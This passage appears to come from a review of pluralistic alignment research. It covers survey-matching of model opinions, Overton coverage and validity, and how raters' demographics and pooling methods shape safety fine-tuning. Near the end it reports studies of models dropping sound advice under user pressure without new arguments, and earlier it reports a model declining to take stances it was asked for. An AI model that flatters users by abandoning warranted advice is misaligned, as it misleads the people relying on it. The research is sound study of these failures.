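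In written replies, a model can also decline to take a stance, which most survey prompts rule out. *MillStone* (2025), a test of nine models on controversial issues, reports that Claude Opus 4 frequently did so even when the prompt explicitly asked for a stance. A distribution rescaled over "agree", "neutral" and "disagree" leaves those refusals out. Other models had the opposite problem of always taking the same side. Llama 3.1 8B's replies supported keeping the US penny in circulation in every trial, so a user who asked repeatedly would never have seen the opposing view.

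Even when a model must choose from listed options, the method used to get its answer affects how well it matches people's answers. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods across ten open models and four political surveys and found significant differences between them. Restricting the model to valid options worked best overall, but this is also the method least like a conversation.

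A proper test would collect many written replies from a model to a survey question, label the position each one takes, and compare the share for each position with the survey's. Meister and colleagues kept to multiple choice because models refuse some controversial requests, nobody knows which prompt wordings are typical of real users, and scoring long answers is expensive and open to bias. Until someone runs such tests, matching a survey's distribution is evidence only about how a model answers surveys.

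### Should a model match public opinion?

Supporters of matching can argue that without it, a small group of developers decides which views a model expresses, whereas a survey gives an outside standard that anyone can check. Matching also preserves minority views. A view held by 5 per cent of people should appear in 5 per cent of answers, but ordinary preference training can reduce it to almost nothing. This matters for simulation too, because a researcher who tests a questionnaire on simulated respondents needs unpopular and unpleasant answers to appear as often as they would among real respondents.

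A model that matches a group's distribution of answers gives each user only one answer sampled from it. Two people who ask for the same advice may therefore get opposite answers, and neither learns how divided opinion is.

A popular view can also be false or harmful. If a fifth of a population wrongly believed that a vaccine caused some illness, a model matched to that population would repeat the error to one user in five. It would repeat common prejudices in the same way.

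Some questions that look like matters of opinion are about how a rule applies. In the hate speech data that Luo and colleagues used, whether a post breaks Canada's Criminal Code depends on the statute and on how courts read it. A poll about whether the post is offensive doesn't measure whether it is illegal. A model that drew verdicts at random in proportion to opinion could also remove one post and leave an identical one up. Lawyers disagree about hard cases, which is a reason to send those posts to a human reviewer.

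Supporters of matching can accept these criticisms and narrow its aim. Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it. Under that division, matching suits simulation and reporting opinion on contested questions, where the model can state the percentages. Overton pluralism suits requests for advice, and steerable pluralism suits a moderator who has to apply one named code. Questions of fact require accurate answers. Liu and colleagues made a similar distinction when they dropped World Values Survey questions that have an objective answer.

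Narrowing the aim leaves part of the problem unsolved, because somebody still has to decide which questions are contested and which answers are reasonable. Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures for Overton replies. Coverage is the share of the positions people support that the reply includes, and validity is the share of the reply's positions that people support. If people support four positions and a reply gives five, including three of those four, its coverage is 75 per cent and its validity 60 per cent. Reporting both stops a model from scoring well by listing every possible view, since unsupported views lower its validity.

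This alternative also needs fewer annotations. Writing an Overton reply requires knowing only which positions exist, not how common each one is. Thirty randomly chosen people have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one who holds a view shared by a tenth of the population, but their answers give only a rough estimate of how common that view is.

### Whose ratings, and how to pool them

If safety training also relies on people's judgements, the choice of people might affect how safe a model is. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five chatbot responses to prompts about gender and rated them on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. People rating the same response disagreed in 85 per cent of cases.

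Men rated the responses 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44 per cent higher on emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27 per cent higher than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe odds rather than distances on the scale. Members of the same group also didn't agree much with each other. Their agreement on toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, well below the usual minimum of 0.667.

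The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on different groups' ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on the ratings of liberals or White participants scored nearly 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on the ratings of conservatives or Black participants. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. The experiment shows that differences between groups' ratings carry over into the trained models. But because GPT-4o-mini judged every model by the same standard, the experiment can't show whether conservatives would prefer the model trained on conservatives' ratings.

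How the researchers handled disagreement made a much larger difference.

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

*Average over seven models, compared with no fine-tuning, from Ali and colleagues.*

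Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, and that including more perspectives improves safety instead of competing with it. The table supports a narrower claim, because averaging the ratings did about as well as keeping every one, even though an average hides who disagreed just as a majority vote does. Keeping the strength of people's judgements may have been what helped. Requiring unanimity probably did badly because it left only about 260 of the 1,761 responses.

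Other results in the paper do show the trade-offs mentioned in its full title. Training for low toxicity and emotional awareness together reduced toxicity by only 0.159, about a third less than the reduction from training for low toxicity alone.

### When the reply follows the user

A model's answers can match the distribution of opinion in a population exactly without ever showing anyone an opposing view. Suppose 500 people want shops closed on Sundays and 500 want them open. If each person tells the model their view and gets an answer that agrees with it, the answers will split 500 to 500, just as opinion does.

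Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that combining preferences is an incomplete basis for pluralism, because all three kinds of pluralism describe a set of outputs, while a user sees one reply, shaped by whatever view that user has just expressed. Preference training makes replies lean further towards the user's view, because raters tend to reward agreement. They therefore recommend that in a conversation the model mark its view as one among several, point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change its position only for a reason.

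To illustrate the problem, the researchers wrote 198 two-turn conversations. In one, the user plans to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. The model advises against it, the user insists without a new argument, and the model gives in. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view after such pressure in 73 per cent of the conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81 per cent of a subset of 100. When Claude changed its position, the coders judged that it had good grounds in 18 per cent of cases and had only given way in 49 per cent.

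The study is small, and neither model is current. A third of the prompts contained claims that were broadly correct, so moving towards the user's view in those cases was not a failure. The coders also counted unclear cases as giving way, so the 49 per cent figure is more likely too high than too low, although the paper states the opposite. The paper also reports an average summary score of 0.21 for Claude, which is hard to reconcile with its scoring rule. A conversation scores zero unless the second reply states the limits of its own view, and only 11.6 per cent of second replies did. The average therefore could not exceed 0.116 unless the researchers left out nearly half of the conversations.

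The argument doesn't depend on that score, and it also applies to Overton replies. A model might set out four positions in its first answer and drop three of them as soon as the user objects. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest adding a standard follow-up message to existing benchmarks that pressures the model to change its answer. This would reveal dropped positions and require one more reply per question. People would still have to judge whether each change of position had a good reason, and they may disagree about that as well.
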